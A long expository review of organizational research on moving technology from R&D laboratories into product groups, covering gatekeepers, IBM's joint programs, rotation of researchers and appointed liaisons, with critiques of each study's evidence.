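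Katz and Tushman predicted that gatekeepers would also improve performance in technical service, because its tasks are local. Gatekeepers did not improve it, and Katz and Tushman suggested that this was because technical service deals with mature technologies, which senior managers understand well enough to keep the staff informed. On this view, a project needs a gatekeeper only when its work is both local and changing quickly.

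*R&D performance as a function of internal communication, project management* by Allen, Lee and Tushman (1980) provides some support for this. Technical service projects did better when the project manager took the main responsibility for linking them to other parts of the organization. However, that finding concerns links inside the company rather than with outsiders.

Another result in Katz and Tushman's data fits the revised theory less well. They had asked how quickly the techniques, skills and information needed on each project were changing. Development projects with gatekeepers tended to be rated higher, both among the more stable projects and among the faster-changing ones. If gatekeepers are useful because of quick change, the relationship should be weaker in the stable projects. Perhaps even the stable development projects changed faster than technical service did. Data from a second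 laboratory would have tested the revised theory better than more analysis of the data that had prompted it.

### Where the gatekeepers went

When Katz and Tushman returned, the laboratory had nearly doubled in size and added a technical ladder alongside the usual route into management. In *An Investigation Into the Managerial Roles and Career Paths of Gatekeepers* (1981), they compared what had happened to the 15 gatekeeping supervisors and 43 others.

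| Position about five years later | Gatekeeping supervisors | Other supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Higher management post | 11 | 16 |
| Technical ladder | 1 | 12 |
| No promotion | 0 | 7 |
| Left the company | 3 | 8 |

The only gatekeeper on the technical ladder had first gone into management and had not succeeded there. This seems odd, because gatekeepers were supposed to be technically strong and the company had created the technical ladder to reward technical ability. Contact inside the laboratory seems to explain much of it. Gatekeepers who rose into management had averaged about 74 internal contacts a week and other supervisors who did so about 71, compared with only about 40 for supervisors who went onto the technical ladder. The gatekeepers also had 4.8 outside conversations a week, against 1.5 for the other supervisors who rose into management. Among supervisors who were not gatekeepers,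 however, outside contact did not distinguish those who rose into management from those who took the technical route.

Promotion rewarded the gatekeepers but may have hurt the projects. None of the 15 was still an ordinary project supervisor. All the gatekeepers in the original survey had worked in their project groups for about two years or more, and Katz and Tushman thought that the necessary inside contacts took time to build. They advised managers to check whether each important technology in a development project had a gatekeeper, and to put gatekeepers where colleagues could easily reach them. They doubted that management could create an interest in outside technology by ordering it, and warned that making the role formal might discourage people from bringing their mistakes and questions to a gatekeeper.

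Gatekeeping supervisors also seemed to benefit the engineers who reported to them. Katz and Tushman (1982) reported in *The Influence of Boundary Spanning Supervision on the Turnover and Promotion* that about 16 percent of engineers who had reported to a gatekeeper left within five years, compared with 30 percent of those whose supervisors had no special communication role. The difference was greatest among engineers under 30, of whom some 84 percent stayed if they had a gatekeeping supervisor and 51 percent if they did not.

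The young people who stayed had talked more with their project supervisor and department head than those who left. Once Katz and Tushman took this into account, having a gatekeeper as supervisor did not improve the prediction of who would stay. Projects in which the gatekeeper was not the supervisor were no better at keeping their younger members than projects without a gatekeeper. So the benefit of having a gatekeeper as supervisor may have come mostly from the supervisor's attention, which a supervisor with no outside contacts could also give.

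Promotions followed a similar pattern. Among engineers who were 27 to 32 at the start, 41.2 percent of those under gatekeepers rose into management, compared with 17.4 percent of the rest, and most of the difference was in development. Katz and Tushman acknowledged that they could not assign engineers to supervisors at random, so gatekeepers may have attracted more promising engineers, or managers may have sent such engineers to them. Katz, Tushman and Allen later found, in *The Influence of Supervisory Promotion and Network Location on Subordinate Careers*, that a supervisor's gatekeeper status influenced subordinates' promotions more than the supervisor's own path up the managerial or technical ladder did. This at least makes it less likely that the engineers were promoted simply because their supervisor was successful.

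### Knowledge coming in and research going out

The gatekeeper comparisons all concern knowledge entering the laboratory from outside the company. Allen, Katz and Tushman called this technology transfer, but when a product group adopts a research result, knowledge moves the other way, out of the laboratory. A gatekeeper who knows what university chemists are doing may not know what the factory needs.

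Katz and Tushman came closest to studying the outward direction when they looked at conversations with the company's marketing and manufacturing staff. The professionals had marked each conversation in the logs as technical problem-solving or administrative. Among the 55 projects that Katz and Tushman could classify clearly for this analysis, development projects had higher ratings when they had more problem-solving conversations with these departments. They also had higher ratings when many members took part in the contact. The pattern for outside consultants was the reverse.

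The idea of local tasks gives a plausible reason for the difference. Manufacturing engineers know about the oven and work with the same products and constraints as the development team, so more members of the team can talk to them without a translator. Different team members may also need to settle different details with the engineers. If this is right, routing all of a development project's contacts through one gatekeeper could improve its dealings with consultants but worsen its dealings with the factory. Allen and colleagues likewise found that development projects benefited far more from good internal communication than research or technical service projects did.

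But a manufacturing department has more reason to talk to a project team when it already expects to use the team's work, and managers have reason to rate such a project highly. This selection effect alone could produce the relationship between contact and performance. Katz and Tushman said their correlations could not show whether communication improved performance or good performance led to more communication, and they thought both were probably happening.

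The ratings also do not establish whether a project's results were adopted. Managers could take cooperation with other parts of the company into account, but a project could be on time, within budget and technically impressive even if no product group wanted the result. Morton's complaint about millimeter-wave transmission at Bell Labs concerned such a project. Finding out whether gatekeepers raised the transfer rate would have required tracking completed projects after they left the laboratory. Five years would have been a reasonable limit, but Katz and Tushman's follow-up traced people's careers rather than what happened to the projects.

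## IBM and the studies that measured transfer itself, 1978–2000

Cohen, Keller and Streeter (1979) compared 18 IBM projects, some successful and some not, to learn what helps a technology move from research to a profitable business. Profitability is a stricter test than transfer, because a product group can adopt a technology and still lose money on it. Including failures was an advance on Myers's study of 567 innovations, all of which had succeeded.

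According to the summary in *Managing Research, Development, and Innovation*, the most important factor was whether research staff fully understood the main technology. This has little to do with communication between groups, and some apparent failures of transfer are really unfinished research. If nobody knows why a process works in the laboratory, a liaison cannot explain to the factory why it has stopped working there.

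Eighteen projects can suggest that a factor like this matters, but they are too few to rank a long list of factors reliably. If, for example, nine had succeeded and nine had failed, and the two groups' work had overlapped in seven of the successes and three of the failures, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15 percent of the time. Hindsight is also a problem, because people looking back on a failed project can easily conclude that nobody had really understood the technology. The textbook recommends the study as a model for companies that want to draw up their own guidelines, which seems reasonable.

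Roberts and Frohman (1978) sorted the links between research and product groups into procedural, human and organizational bridges. A procedural bridge is a shared way of working, such as planning a project jointly. An example of a human bridge is moving a researcher into the product group along with the project. An organizational bridge is a unit whose job is to get results across, such as a team that develops promising prototypes until a product group is ready to take them. These categories help describe what a company does, but they cannot show which bridge raises the transfer rate.

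### IBM's joint programs

IBM combined procedural and human bridges in what it called joint programs. Frederich and Andrews give the company's account in *Innovation*. IBM had modeled its research division on Bell Labs, and the prevailing view was that "splendid isolation" was appropriate and even necessary because budgets and deadlines would only distract the best researchers. IBM seems to have copied the separation at Bell Labs but overlooked the branch laboratories and systems engineers that made up for it.

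Until the 1970s, IBM Research got all its money through the corporation and had few formal ties to the divisions that built and sold products. The National Academies' *Industrial Attitudes Toward Research*, an appendix on the computer industry, describes a similar arrangement at a large company it does not name. The company funded a research division of more than 1,000 people through a levy on its other divisions. Its director of computer science research estimated that researchers had proposed more than 90 percent of the projects. The product divisions had little part in suggesting ideas, and the director turned down about three-quarters of those proposed.

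IBM's other divisions grew impatient with paying for research that brought them no immediate benefit. Under the joint programs, IBM Research received only part of its budget from the corporation and had to get the rest from the product divisions. IBM Research matched every dollar a division put into its joint program. A division that spent $2 million therefore got $4 million of work related to its products, while IBM Research kept some money for projects no division had asked for.

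Employees of IBM's product divisions worked on, and sometimes directed, projects in the research laboratories. Researchers often moved their offices to a manufacturing or development site. If a product they had worked on came off the line with too many faults, or a customer had trouble with it, the company could call them back to help. Frederich and Andrews write that many researchers often stayed in hotels in Burlington, Poughkeepsie and other towns where IBM had plants and development laboratories.

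A researcher who may have to go back and fix a product has a reason to think about faults earlier. But production problems take time away from research, which separating the groups was supposed to prevent. Frederich and Andrews admit that IBM Research was not enthusiastic about the changes. They give no figures on how many joint projects the divisions adopted, or how that compared with other research.

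IBM's joint programs were well over a decade old by around 1991, but IBM Research still resembled a university, according to MIT Technology Review's *Old Dogs Can Learn New Tricks* (2001). Its researchers often declined to work on transfer because they had not joined IBM to solve urgent problems on a manufacturing line, and the work would mean fewer publications. The company's reward system gave them little reason to change their minds, since a researcher could do well on scientific reputation alone.

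The two accounts also disagree about when the divisions began funding research directly. Frederich and Andrews date this to the 1970s, but MIT Technology Review describes research before the crisis of 1992 as essentially paid for by a tax on the business units, and treats direct funding as part of the reforms that followed. Perhaps the joint programs began early and stayed small until IBM was in trouble. In that case, the busy exchange of staff that Frederich and Andrews describe may have been typical of only some laboratories or decades at IBM Research.

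IBM missed some large opportunities. Its researchers made breakthroughs in RISC, a processor design based on simple instructions, and in relational databases, which store information in linked tables. MIT Technology Review notes that these advances fueled the rise of Sun and Oracle while IBM's own businesses languished. We can infer little about the overall transfer rate from two famous misses, but they show that joint programs did not ensure that IBM would be first to profit from its best research.

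After IBM's record loss in 1992, many research managers also served as relationship manager for one of the company's businesses. When that business had a pressing technical problem, the manager had to find someone in the research division who could solve it. This made the manager an appointed liaison as well as the head of a research area. MIT Technology Review presents the reforms as a success. IBM did recover, but it also changed its licensing, its customer projects and its willingness to use outside technology, so the recovery cannot show what the relationship managers contributed.

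Taft (2003) reported in *IBMs R&D Work as One* that Paul Horn, IBM's research director, said all the company's products and software began as joint efforts between research and product divisions. Horn considered this pairing unique to IBM. If all products literally began this way, nobody could have measured the effect of joint work inside IBM, because there were no other products to compare. A comparison in earlier years would have been subject to the selection effect, because divisions funded work they already wanted.

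### When people move and the technology does not

Six cases from Sweden show more clearly what moving staff can and cannot do. In *Technology Transfer* (2006), Larsson, Wall and colleagues described five successful transfers and one failure, involving a large company's research unit, a university and several product companies. Larsson and Wall worked in corporate research at the engineering group ABB.

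One success was a prototype of a robot automation concept that people in the business unit had argued about for years. The researchers met the business unit every week and, during some intensive periods, moved their laboratory there. From the start, they insisted that the business unit name someone to receive the technology. The business unit eventually hired a person who had worked on the project as a temporary employee of the research unit. Larsson and colleagues call this person the "perfect" receiver, but acknowledge that few projects will be lucky enough to have one.

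In another case, university researchers developed a tool for designing the software in embedded systems, the small computers built into machines. One of them went to work as a consultant at the company adopting the tool, and Larsson and colleagues credit this move with most of the project's success. The consultant was not the only link, though, since a senior specialist at the company had also accepted the first prototype and the engineers needed at least two days of training.

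The failed project had many of the same advantages. Over three years, a university developed a tool for predicting whether an industrial control system would respond in time. The university worked closely with the company's research unit, and during the last year the partners used job rotation and met often with everyone involved. The product company wanted the tool and had people with the skills to maintain it. But the software was complicated, the company could not hire at the time, and it decided that the tool did not justify assigning the developers needed to take over the source code.

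In Gruber and Marquis's terms, the product company had a need but no demand. The rotation may also have been in the wrong place. Larsson and colleagues describe it as part of the university's work with the research unit, so it may never have put anyone into the product company, which joined only in the final year. The project still had some success, since the university and the research unit packaged the tool so that others could use it easily, and people did use it. It might even count as a success under a definition of transfer that requires only adoption and use.

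Larsson and colleagues conclude that moving people with the technology helps, because the receiving side gains both competence and a sense of ownership. The cases make this plausible, but they cannot show how much it helps, because only one was a failure and the authors came from the organizations involved.

### A company that counted its projects

Sumitomo Electric, a Japanese manufacturer of materials, components and equipment, had enough projects to calculate rates. In *An Analysis of R&D Project Performance from Research to Commercialization*, Osawa and Miyazaki (2005) used the company's records for 1997 to 2002, excluding projects still at the exploratory stage. They surveyed project leaders about how far each project had gone and followed new products through an annual questionnaire. The percentages below refer to all projects that had ended by 2004.

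| Stage reached | What counted | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Technology transfer | A technology ready for commercial use passed to a business unit or a new development unit | 56% |
| Commercialization | The unit marketed a product and made some sales, not counting samples | 41% |
| Commercial success | Within five years, the product exceeded its sales target and reached the required profit | 24% |

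Osawa and Miyazaki count a technology as transferred once it reaches the receiving unit, whether or not that unit uses it. By this definition, 56 percent of projects led to a transfer. If transfer also required use, the rate would be between 41 and 56 percent. Sixteen percent of the projects ended during the research stage, and excluding them would raise the 56 percent rate to about 67 percent. The study sets no time limit for a transfer.

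Osawa and Miyazaki compared projects by market, type of product and stage of research, but did not test any human link. Transfer rates were relatively low for projects aimed at the automobile market and for projects to develop whole systems rather than materials, parts or equipment. A company that moved its researchers mainly in one line of business could easily mistake such differences for an effect of the moves.

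Of the projects that never reached a receiving unit, 49 percent failed because of technical problems, 42 percent because of the market, and 9 percent for other reasons, such as absorption into another project. In two-thirds of the technical failures, the technology did not perform well enough, and in the rest it cost too much. A liaison could not have fixed a material that did not work, but a production engineer might have noticed sooner that it would be too expensive.

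Better contact might have helped more with the market failures. In 43 percent of them, the existing market was small and clearly would not grow much. These projects made up about 8 percent of the total, and a business unit that knew its customers might have spotted some of them before the company spent years on the research. Such advice might not always have helped, though. Many of the information and communications projects relied on forecasts made before the technology bubble burst, and the business units may well have shared the optimism.

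Poor communication is not one of the study's categories of failure, so the figures cannot show how common it was. A project leader whose technology met its targets but never interested a business unit would probably have attributed the failure to the market, even if the two sides had hardly spoken.

### Satisfied users

Leonard and Sinha (2011) focused on users' contact with developers in *Developer-User Interaction and User Satisfaction in Internal Technology Transfer*, a study of software tools that companies had developed for their own operating units. The study was first published in 1993, when Leonard used the name Leonard-Barton. Leonard and Sinha concluded that effective transfer depends on a tool's cost, quality and compatibility with existing work, and also on two kinds of interaction between developers and users. The first is user involvement in development, and the second is mutual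 adaptation, in which developers and users both make changes to fit the tool and the work together. For instance, the developers of a scheduling program might add a screen for night-shift supervisors, while the supervisors start recording delays in a form that the program can read.

This study therefore tested a human link, although not a gatekeeper, an appointed liaison or a researcher who moved. It measured user satisfaction, which can differ greatly from the transfer rate. If 20 units try a tool and only the five that like it keep it, a survey of current users will find high satisfaction, but the transfer rate will be 25 percent. If headquarters orders all 20 to use the tool, the rate will be 100 percent even if many users hate it. People who helped design a tool may also overrate it. Still, user satisfaction is closer to what a product group experiences than the managers' ratings in Katz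 and Tushman's laboratory, because the people giving the ratings had to work with the result.

### Overstretched teams in aerospace and cars

LeanTEC came closest to measuring contact and transfer in the same projects. Boeing and the US Air Force set up this program to find out why some technologies went into production quickly and others did not. It ran from 1998 to 2002 and ended with a manual of recommended procedures (Shroyer, 2002, *Lean Transition of Emerging Industrial Capability (LeanTEC)*). *The Wrong Kind of Lean* (Lucas, Noel and colleagues, 2000), an earlier paper from the program, used reports on 291 aerospace and automotive projects.

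Each informant described one project that he or she knew well. Two of the questions concerned staffing: whether team members had too many other tasks and teams, and whether the team lacked any key skill. Lucas and colleagues rated a team's staffing as weak if the informant reported either problem, even to some extent. They rated it as strong if the informant firmly denied both, and adequate if the denials were less firm. By this measure, 42 percent of the teams had weak staffing, although almost all managers at these companies had believed that their teams had what they needed.

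The informants also reported whether the technology had gone fully into production. They could choose gentler answers than failure, such as that it had been set aside for later use or that production had adopted parts of it. This was a sensible precaution, since many informants had worked on the projects themselves.

| | Weak staffing | Adequate staffing | Strong staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology went fully into production | 56% | 66% | 80% |
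| Many joint planning meetings with production or the internal customer | 32% | 41% | 54% |
| Many unscheduled discussions with them | 57% | 73% | 81% |
| No trouble with departments rejecting the team's ideas | 43% | 52% | 62% |

The difference in the first row between weak and strong staffing is 24 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 8 to 39), so the relationship is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The overall rate of 64 percent is less reliable as an estimate of how often technologies reach production, because people asked to describe a project they know well may favor one that did.

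Lucas and colleagues explained why it matters when a team lacks a specialist. The team can telephone an expert, but someone who has not heard the earlier discussion may not realize that the team has asked the wrong question. A correct answer can then mislead the team. This communication impedance between colleagues in the same company is a reason to make specialists members of the team rather than consult them occasionally. A consulted expert also has less reason to defend the team's design when a department later objects to it.

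The companies had set up many projects as integrated product teams, formal groups meant to bring together all the necessary specialties. About 40 percent of these 201 teams still had weak staffing, compared with roughly 64 percent of the 59 other teams for which informants answered both questions. A company that counts the specialists assigned to its product teams may therefore be including people who have no time for the work and rarely come to meetings.

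Engineers may leave a failing project, so an informant may later remember it as short of staff even if the shortage did not cause the failure. To address this, Lucas and colleagues looked only at the 166 projects in which at least part of the technology had reached production. Among these, 34 percent of the weakly staffed projects needed serious engineering changes after production had begun, compared with 8 percent of the strongly staffed ones. Lucas and colleagues took this as grounds for setting other explanations aside, but the comparison does not rule them all out. Managers may still have given their best people to the projects with the best prospects, and an informant who remembers a painful project may be readier to say that it lacked staff.

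The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about human links. It asked about contact between developers and the people who would have to use their work, but it compared that contact with staffing rather than with transfer. Strongly staffed teams had more contact and more often got their technology into production, but this does not show that teams with more contact were more likely to succeed. The correlations with staffing are weak, between about 0.15 and 0.2, and would be compatible with almost any relationship between contact and transfer, including none. Lucas and colleagues had data on both contact and transfer for many of the same projects, so they could have compared production rates for teams that often talked to production staff and teams that seldom did.

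## Moving researchers along with their technology, 1980s and 1990s

Moving a researcher into a product group avoids the trouble that Lucas and colleagues saw when teams had to telephone an expert for advice. But companies move people between research and product groups for several reasons, and evidence that supports one kind of move may not support another.

### Four kinds of move

In the most thorough kind of transfer, a researcher moves permanently with their own project. The researcher brings unwritten know-how and remembers why the research group rejected the obvious alternatives, and their career now depends on the product.

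Few researchers suit every stage of the work, though. Roberts lectured on this at a seminar that Biritz (1981) summarized for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization in *Aspects of Industrial Research and Development*. In Roberts's scheme, research needs a creative scientist and a gatekeeper, development needs someone to push the idea inside the company and a senior manager to back it, and commercialization needs a project manager and the person pushing the idea. Roberts thought one scientist would rarely follow a project through these roles and end up running the new business. A permanent move also takes an experienced member from the research group, and it can leave the product group with a specialist in a problem it has already solved.

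Researchers are more likely to accept a temporary assignment with a right to return than a permanent transfer. Roberts recommended lending research staff to the receiving group when the project moves. They can help through the first difficult months, then bring back what they have learned about the factory or the customers. But a six-month loan may end before some faults appear, and product engineers may leave the hard problems to the visitor instead of learning to solve them. IBM's joint programs reduced the first risk by letting the company call researchers back.

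Roberts also recommended moving someone from the receiving group into research before the handover. Such an engineer can tell the researchers about production limits while the design is still easy to change, for example that the line allows only eight seconds for a coating to harden. The engineer then returns to the product group knowing both the technology and the people who developed it. With this kind of move, the product group gives up a capable engineer months before it sees any benefit, which may be why such moves were uncommon. Allen told the same seminar that in most companies hardly anyone moved into research and development from other departments.

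Routine career rotation is not tied to a particular project. An engineer spends some years in each of several departments and takes along acquaintances and a sense of how other people work, but any specific technology moves only by luck. The best argument for this kind of rotation is that regular newcomers might keep a group with fixed membership from becoming isolated. *Project Performance and Group Longevity*, which draws on data from 50 research and development project groups, argues that long-established groups tend to perform worse and innovate less over time when they isolate themselves from important parts of the organization and the outside world. Existing members could also prevent this isolation, at lower cost, by keeping up their own contacts.

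### The evidence behind Allen's advice

Allen was the best-known advocate of moving people. He made the case to European research managers in Berlin in May 1990, in a conference paper that became *People and technology transfer* (1990). In the slides for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Knowledge Management*, he called the human mind the best "package" for knowledge and wrote that moving people could mean moving them between organizations or places.

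Diagrams in another set of slides from MIT OpenCourseWare show how transferring one engineer could help many people. An engineer moves from group A to group B but stays in touch with former colleagues. People in group B can then ask the newcomer whom to call in group A. If the engineer keeps five contacts in A and has eight colleagues in B, the engineer could introduce 40 pairs of people. Most of those introductions will never happen, but even a few would give the company more links than the engineer could maintain alone. The introductions could also help a project that began after the move.

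Some of the supporting data come from 19 aerospace engineers whom Allen and colleagues studied in the 1960s. All 13 engineers with a link through their own or a colleague's move had used a contact in another division, compared with two of the six without such a link. A pattern this strong would occur by chance about 0.4 percent of the time. One of those two had met an engineer in the other division through a shared supplier, and the other had gone through that division's sales organization, much as an outsider would.

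These answers may exaggerate the pattern, because the researchers seem to have learned of colleagues' moves mainly by asking engineers how they had made contact. An engineer with no contact in another division might have sat beside someone who used to work there and never mentioned it. Having a contact also didn't mean using it regularly, and only two of these engineers drew on another division's information for the work they reported each week.

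Kanno's survey of 139 engineers at a Japanese chemical company found extra contact only in the first year after a move, but it included just 12 recent movers. Some of their extra contact may have been about unfinished work from the old job. Fading contacts are not a serious problem for a company handing over a project, since the product group probably has most of its questions in the first year. But they are a bad sign for routine rotation, which depends on contacts that are still useful years later.

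Allen's findings on international gatekeepers, who had typically worked abroad, are more encouraging. According to Biritz, studying abroad was not enough to make someone in Ireland an international gatekeeper. The gatekeepers lost their foreign contacts slowly and could revive them at conferences and trade shows. Most of the successful ones kept a strong link with at least one gatekeeper in the country where they had worked.

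This contradicts Kanno's result less than it seems to, because Allen was describing people who were still acting as international gatekeepers. An engineer who came home from Germany and lost touch with everyone there would not have been among them, so the gatekeepers' contacts would look durable even if most contacts were not.

Allen also told the seminar that communication between research and development and another department was directly proportional to the number of people who had moved there from research and development. Hardly anyone moved to finance, for example, and researchers often had trouble with finance. Moves could well improve communication, but researchers are also more likely to hear about and get jobs in departments that already work closely with research. Biritz's notes give Allen's conclusion without the underlying figures, so there is no way to judge how much of the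 relationship this second effect explains.

Allen therefore had reasonable evidence that people who move keep some of their contacts, at least for a while. The slides support the broader advice with data from the twin projects, which compared people with written material as sources of ideas. Those data give good reason to doubt that documents are enough, but they do not compare a team that received a researcher with a team that could telephone one.

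### Careers in Japanese companies

Japanese companies looked like a good place to study rotation because their engineers often changed departments but seldom changed employers. A company could therefore hope to benefit for decades from the contacts an engineer had made.

*Comparative Study of the Training, Careers and Organization of Engineers* (Sakakibara and Westney, 1985) compared engineers in the American and Japanese computer industries. According to *The Organization and Geography of Japanese R and D* (1994), case studies by Sakakibara and Westney and a broader survey by Lynn and others found that Japanese engineers communicated with manufacturing more often than American engineers did.

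Rotation is one possible reason, but Japanese and American companies differed in other ways that would produce the same result. The 1994 article also cites work by Imai and others on how closely Japanese companies integrated research, product development and manufacturing. If a project includes production engineers from the start, its researchers will talk to manufacturing whether or not they have worked there. Frequent communication also doesn't necessarily mean that technology was transferred.

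In *Interfunctional Transfers of Engineers in Japan* (1998), Kusunoki and Numagami studied one large Japanese manufacturer that invested heavily in research and development. They analyzed how often engineers moved between functions, when in their careers, and in what patterns, to check the popular image of Japanese job rotation. They suggested that these moves may help a company integrate the work of its functions, and that this ability is deeply embedded in the social context of the engineering organization. They inferred the benefit from the pattern of moves and did not measure it. If they are right about the social context, a company elsewhere could copy the schedule of moves and still not get the same cooperation.

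The reason for an engineer's move also matters. *Promotion of R&D Professionals in Japan* reports that Japanese research and development staff had worked outside their specialty several times, mainly in other research, design or development jobs, in production, and in marketing or sales. It credits earlier work by Kusunoki and Numagami with identifying several purposes for such moves, including passing on knowledge, coordinating functions, training people and finding them suitable jobs. Moves made for training or job-matching need not transfer any technology. A simple count of moves would not distinguish a chemist who follows a new resin into the factory from one who spends two years in the sales office to learn about customers.

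Japanese companies also lent employees to one another, a practice called *shukko*. *Shukko (Employee Transfers) and Tacit Knowledge Exchange in Japanese Supply Networks* describes it as an effective way to build relationships between electronics companies and their suppliers. But *shukko* was most common between companies that already had ties such as shared ownership, so the exchanges may have resulted from trust as well as built it. These companies would probably have cooperated fairly well without *shukko*. Matsushita, a large electronics company, appeared to coordinate and motivate its suppliers without it.

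### Arriving as a newcomer

Researchers who move also have to fit into the organization they join. Lee and Allen (1981), in *Organizational Integration of New Technical Staff as a Function of the Nature of Work*, used communication data from the Midwestern laboratory that Katz and Tushman had studied. They compared 68 people who had been there for less than two years with 175 who had been there longer. They chose two years because Gerstberger had found in 1971 that new technical staff took about that long to become part of an organization's communication network. Until then, newcomers had fewer contacts and tended to talk to one another.

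| Average for each person | Veterans | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical conversations a week inside the laboratory | 29.4 | 24.8 |
| With other parts of the company | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| With people outside the company | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Publications a year | 0.16 | 0.43 |

The overall gap inside the laboratory was modest, and chance would produce one that large about 6 percent of the time. Newcomers talked to people in their own division about as much as veterans did, but they had less contact with the laboratory's other divisions. In research, newcomers had slightly less than half as much of this contact as veterans, and in development they had less than a third as much. In technical service, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

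In this laboratory, development projects with more contact with production and marketing received higher ratings, and Lee and Allen found the same for contact with other laboratory divisions. Newcomers in development lacked these contacts, especially where technology or markets were changing fast. There, they had about half as many contacts with production as veterans, less than half as many with marketing and only one-sixth as many with other divisions. The direction of these differences is more trustworthy than their exact size, because the groups were small. Lee and Allen divided 68 newcomers among three kinds of work, then divided those in development again.

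In research, by contrast, higher ratings went with more contact with outside professionals, and newcomers had about as much of this contact as veterans. Having few contacts in other divisions did not seem to hurt research projects. Lee and Allen's explanation is that research is a universal task, so a researcher who changes employers has less to relearn than a development engineer. Technical service, like development, requires local knowledge, but its staff need a narrower range of contacts inside the company, so Lee and Allen thought its newcomers were easier to absorb.

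This is a problem for anyone who wants to move researchers into product groups, because the move takes them from work where being new is fairly easy to work where it is hardest. A chemist with ten years in the research group may know the process better than anyone and still not know which production supervisor must approve stopping the line for a trial.

Lee and Allen's newcomers, however, came from outside the company, and about 70 percent of them had worked elsewhere. A researcher who moves internally already knows people in the research group and perhaps in other parts of the laboratory. In development, outside hires most lacked contact with other laboratory divisions, so internal movers may start with an important advantage. Their advantage would be smaller with marketing and production, because researchers in this laboratory had little contact with either, however long they had been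 there.

The two-year figure is also uncertain because Lee and Allen compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they settled in. Some newcomers who never made contacts may have left before they could count as veterans, which would make the veterans look better connected even if nobody's contacts improved. Katz and Tushman's follow-up makes this plausible, since the young engineers who left had talked less with their supervisors and department heads than those who stayed.

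A six-month assignment may be long enough for a researcher who only has to explain one process to five engineers, but it seems short for making the researcher a full member of the product group. Lee and Allen cite Pelz and Andrews's 1966 finding that new members were most creative in their first three years but most useful overall only after at least four or five years in the organization. A company could speed this up by following Allen's advice to put new staff where they would have to work with people who already had many contacts.

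### What the research group and the mover give up

Research groups can repeatedly lose people to successful projects. Roberts described money and staff moving steadily toward development and commercialization, where managers can more easily measure progress and justify the expense. By the time a major product is ready, most of the people are working on it, research is "bare" and nothing new is on the way, so the company has to send staff back into research. Roberts gave Polaroid as an example and thought the cycle most dangerous in businesses that need long-range research, such as chemicals, pharmaceuticals and large computer systems.

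Even a modest rotation program noticeably affects a research group. Suppose a group of 30 sends three experienced members to product groups each year and replaces them immediately with people from outside. If newcomers need two years to settle in, about six of the 30 will be settling in at any time. If they need four years to become fully useful, the number is about 12. Two-year loans avoid training permanent replacements, but six people will always be away. The loss is greater than these headcounts if the group's best people are also the most likely to move.

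A researcher who moves into development risks falling behind in the original field. Lee and Allen wrote that most veteran development engineers soon could not keep up with outside developments, partly because of the burden of daily design work. Veteran researchers kept their outside contacts. As far as the comparison shows, nobody in the study had switched between research and development, so it is not direct evidence of what happens to researchers who move. But they would take on the same daily work as the development engineers, and those who hoped to return to research and publish would have good reason to worry.

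*Work Roles and Careers of R&D Scientists in Network Organizations* (Lam, 2005) describes how stronger competition in the 1980s led many companies to move research and development into their business units. Scientists' careers increasingly combined technical work with management, or took them from project to project and across functions. Earlier studies that Lam cites found that research staff became unsure of their roles, felt insecure, and thought that the company was blocking their careers and wasting their abilities. Companies were also cutting their central laboratories and the traditional technical career path, so the staff might have felt much the same without changing jobs.

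Lam interviewed staff at five large companies in Britain, including a specialist chemicals company where the business units had taken over research and development so completely that the central group had only about 45 people, who mainly coordinated and kept up contacts. A right to return is of little use to a researcher if the research group has shrunk that much in the meantime. Lam argues that companies that ran down their own research became more vulnerable to rapid technological change from the mid-1990s, and could find it harder to accept outside knowledge because they had too few people who understood it.

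### Separating the move from the project

None of these studies separates the effect of moving a researcher from the quality of the project that moved. *Mobility and innovation in an R & D organization* (Anderson, 1984) stays within a single organization, which avoids the national differences that complicate the Japanese evidence. The selection effect remains, because managers still decide whom to move and inventive people may be more willing to go.

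A product manager who takes on a researcher permanently usually has to find a salary, a desk and some equipment, which counts as real demand for the technology by Gruber and Marquis's test. We should therefore expect projects that arrive with their researchers to do better even if the researchers contribute nothing afterwards. The product group also gains another worker, which might help a short-staffed team regardless of what the person knows.

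A later study of engineers in a multinational company measured costs, which the earlier research had not done. *The Nuances of Knowledge Transfer*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that costs were lower when a unit used more advanced technologies and when its engineers had experience with them. But a unit gained less from an arriving engineer's experience the more that experience overlapped with its own. Helfat, one of the researchers, explained that an engineer might bring knowledge of a technology the unit had never used.

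This is encouraging for moves out of research, because a product group normally has no experience with a technology that researchers have just developed. But the engineers in that study carried expertise between units of a company, which is different from following an unproven prototype into its first product. Lower costs are also not a measure of how many research projects the company adopted.

A fair test would start with completed projects that product groups had already agreed to fund. A company would draw lots to choose which projects' researchers moved with their work, and would give each of the other projects an equally capable engineer from elsewhere, who could telephone the researchers. It would then compare the two groups' three-year transfer rates. The main difficulty is finding enough projects. If product groups adopted eight of ten projects with their own researchers and five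 of ten without, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 35 percent of the time. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take roughly 40 projects in each group. Few companies complete 80 suitable projects in a few years, so several would probably have to pool their results and agree beforehand on what counts as adoption.

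## Appointing people as liaisons, 1967–1992

A company that does not want to move its researchers can appoint someone to keep two groups in touch. This is cheaper than rotation and easier to reverse, since the appointee usually keeps the same desk and manager. In the best-known study of whether such appointments transfer technology, the appointees used more of the research themselves but had little success in spreading it to colleagues.

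### The case for integrators

The argument for formal linking jobs came from research on how companies coordinate their departments. Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), in *Organization and environment*, compared six American organizations that made plastics, two that made packaged foods and two that made containers. They asked managers about their goals, how far ahead they planned, how they dealt with colleagues and how formal their departments were. The more the departments differed in these ways, the more "differentiated" the company was. Managers also rated how well each pair of departments worked together, which Lawrence and Lorsch called integration. They measured performance by changes in profits and sales and by the share of sales from new products.

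Departments that differed more usually had more trouble working together. Yet the two most successful of the six plastics companies had the best integration and were also among the most differentiated. They had let researchers and production managers keep their own ways of thinking, and put effort into connecting them. Morton's advice to pair a barrier with a bond follows much the same reasoning.

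Much of this effort came from people whom Lawrence and Lorsch called integrators. Their titles included product manager and program coordinator, and their main task was to get departments to agree. The best plastics company had a department of them and permanent cross-departmental teams at three levels of management. The best food company used individual integrators and temporary teams. The best container company, whose products hardly changed, relied on ordinary contact between managers and the usual chain of command. In a later tabulation, 22 percent of managers in plastics had integrating roles, compared with 17 percent in foods and none in containers.

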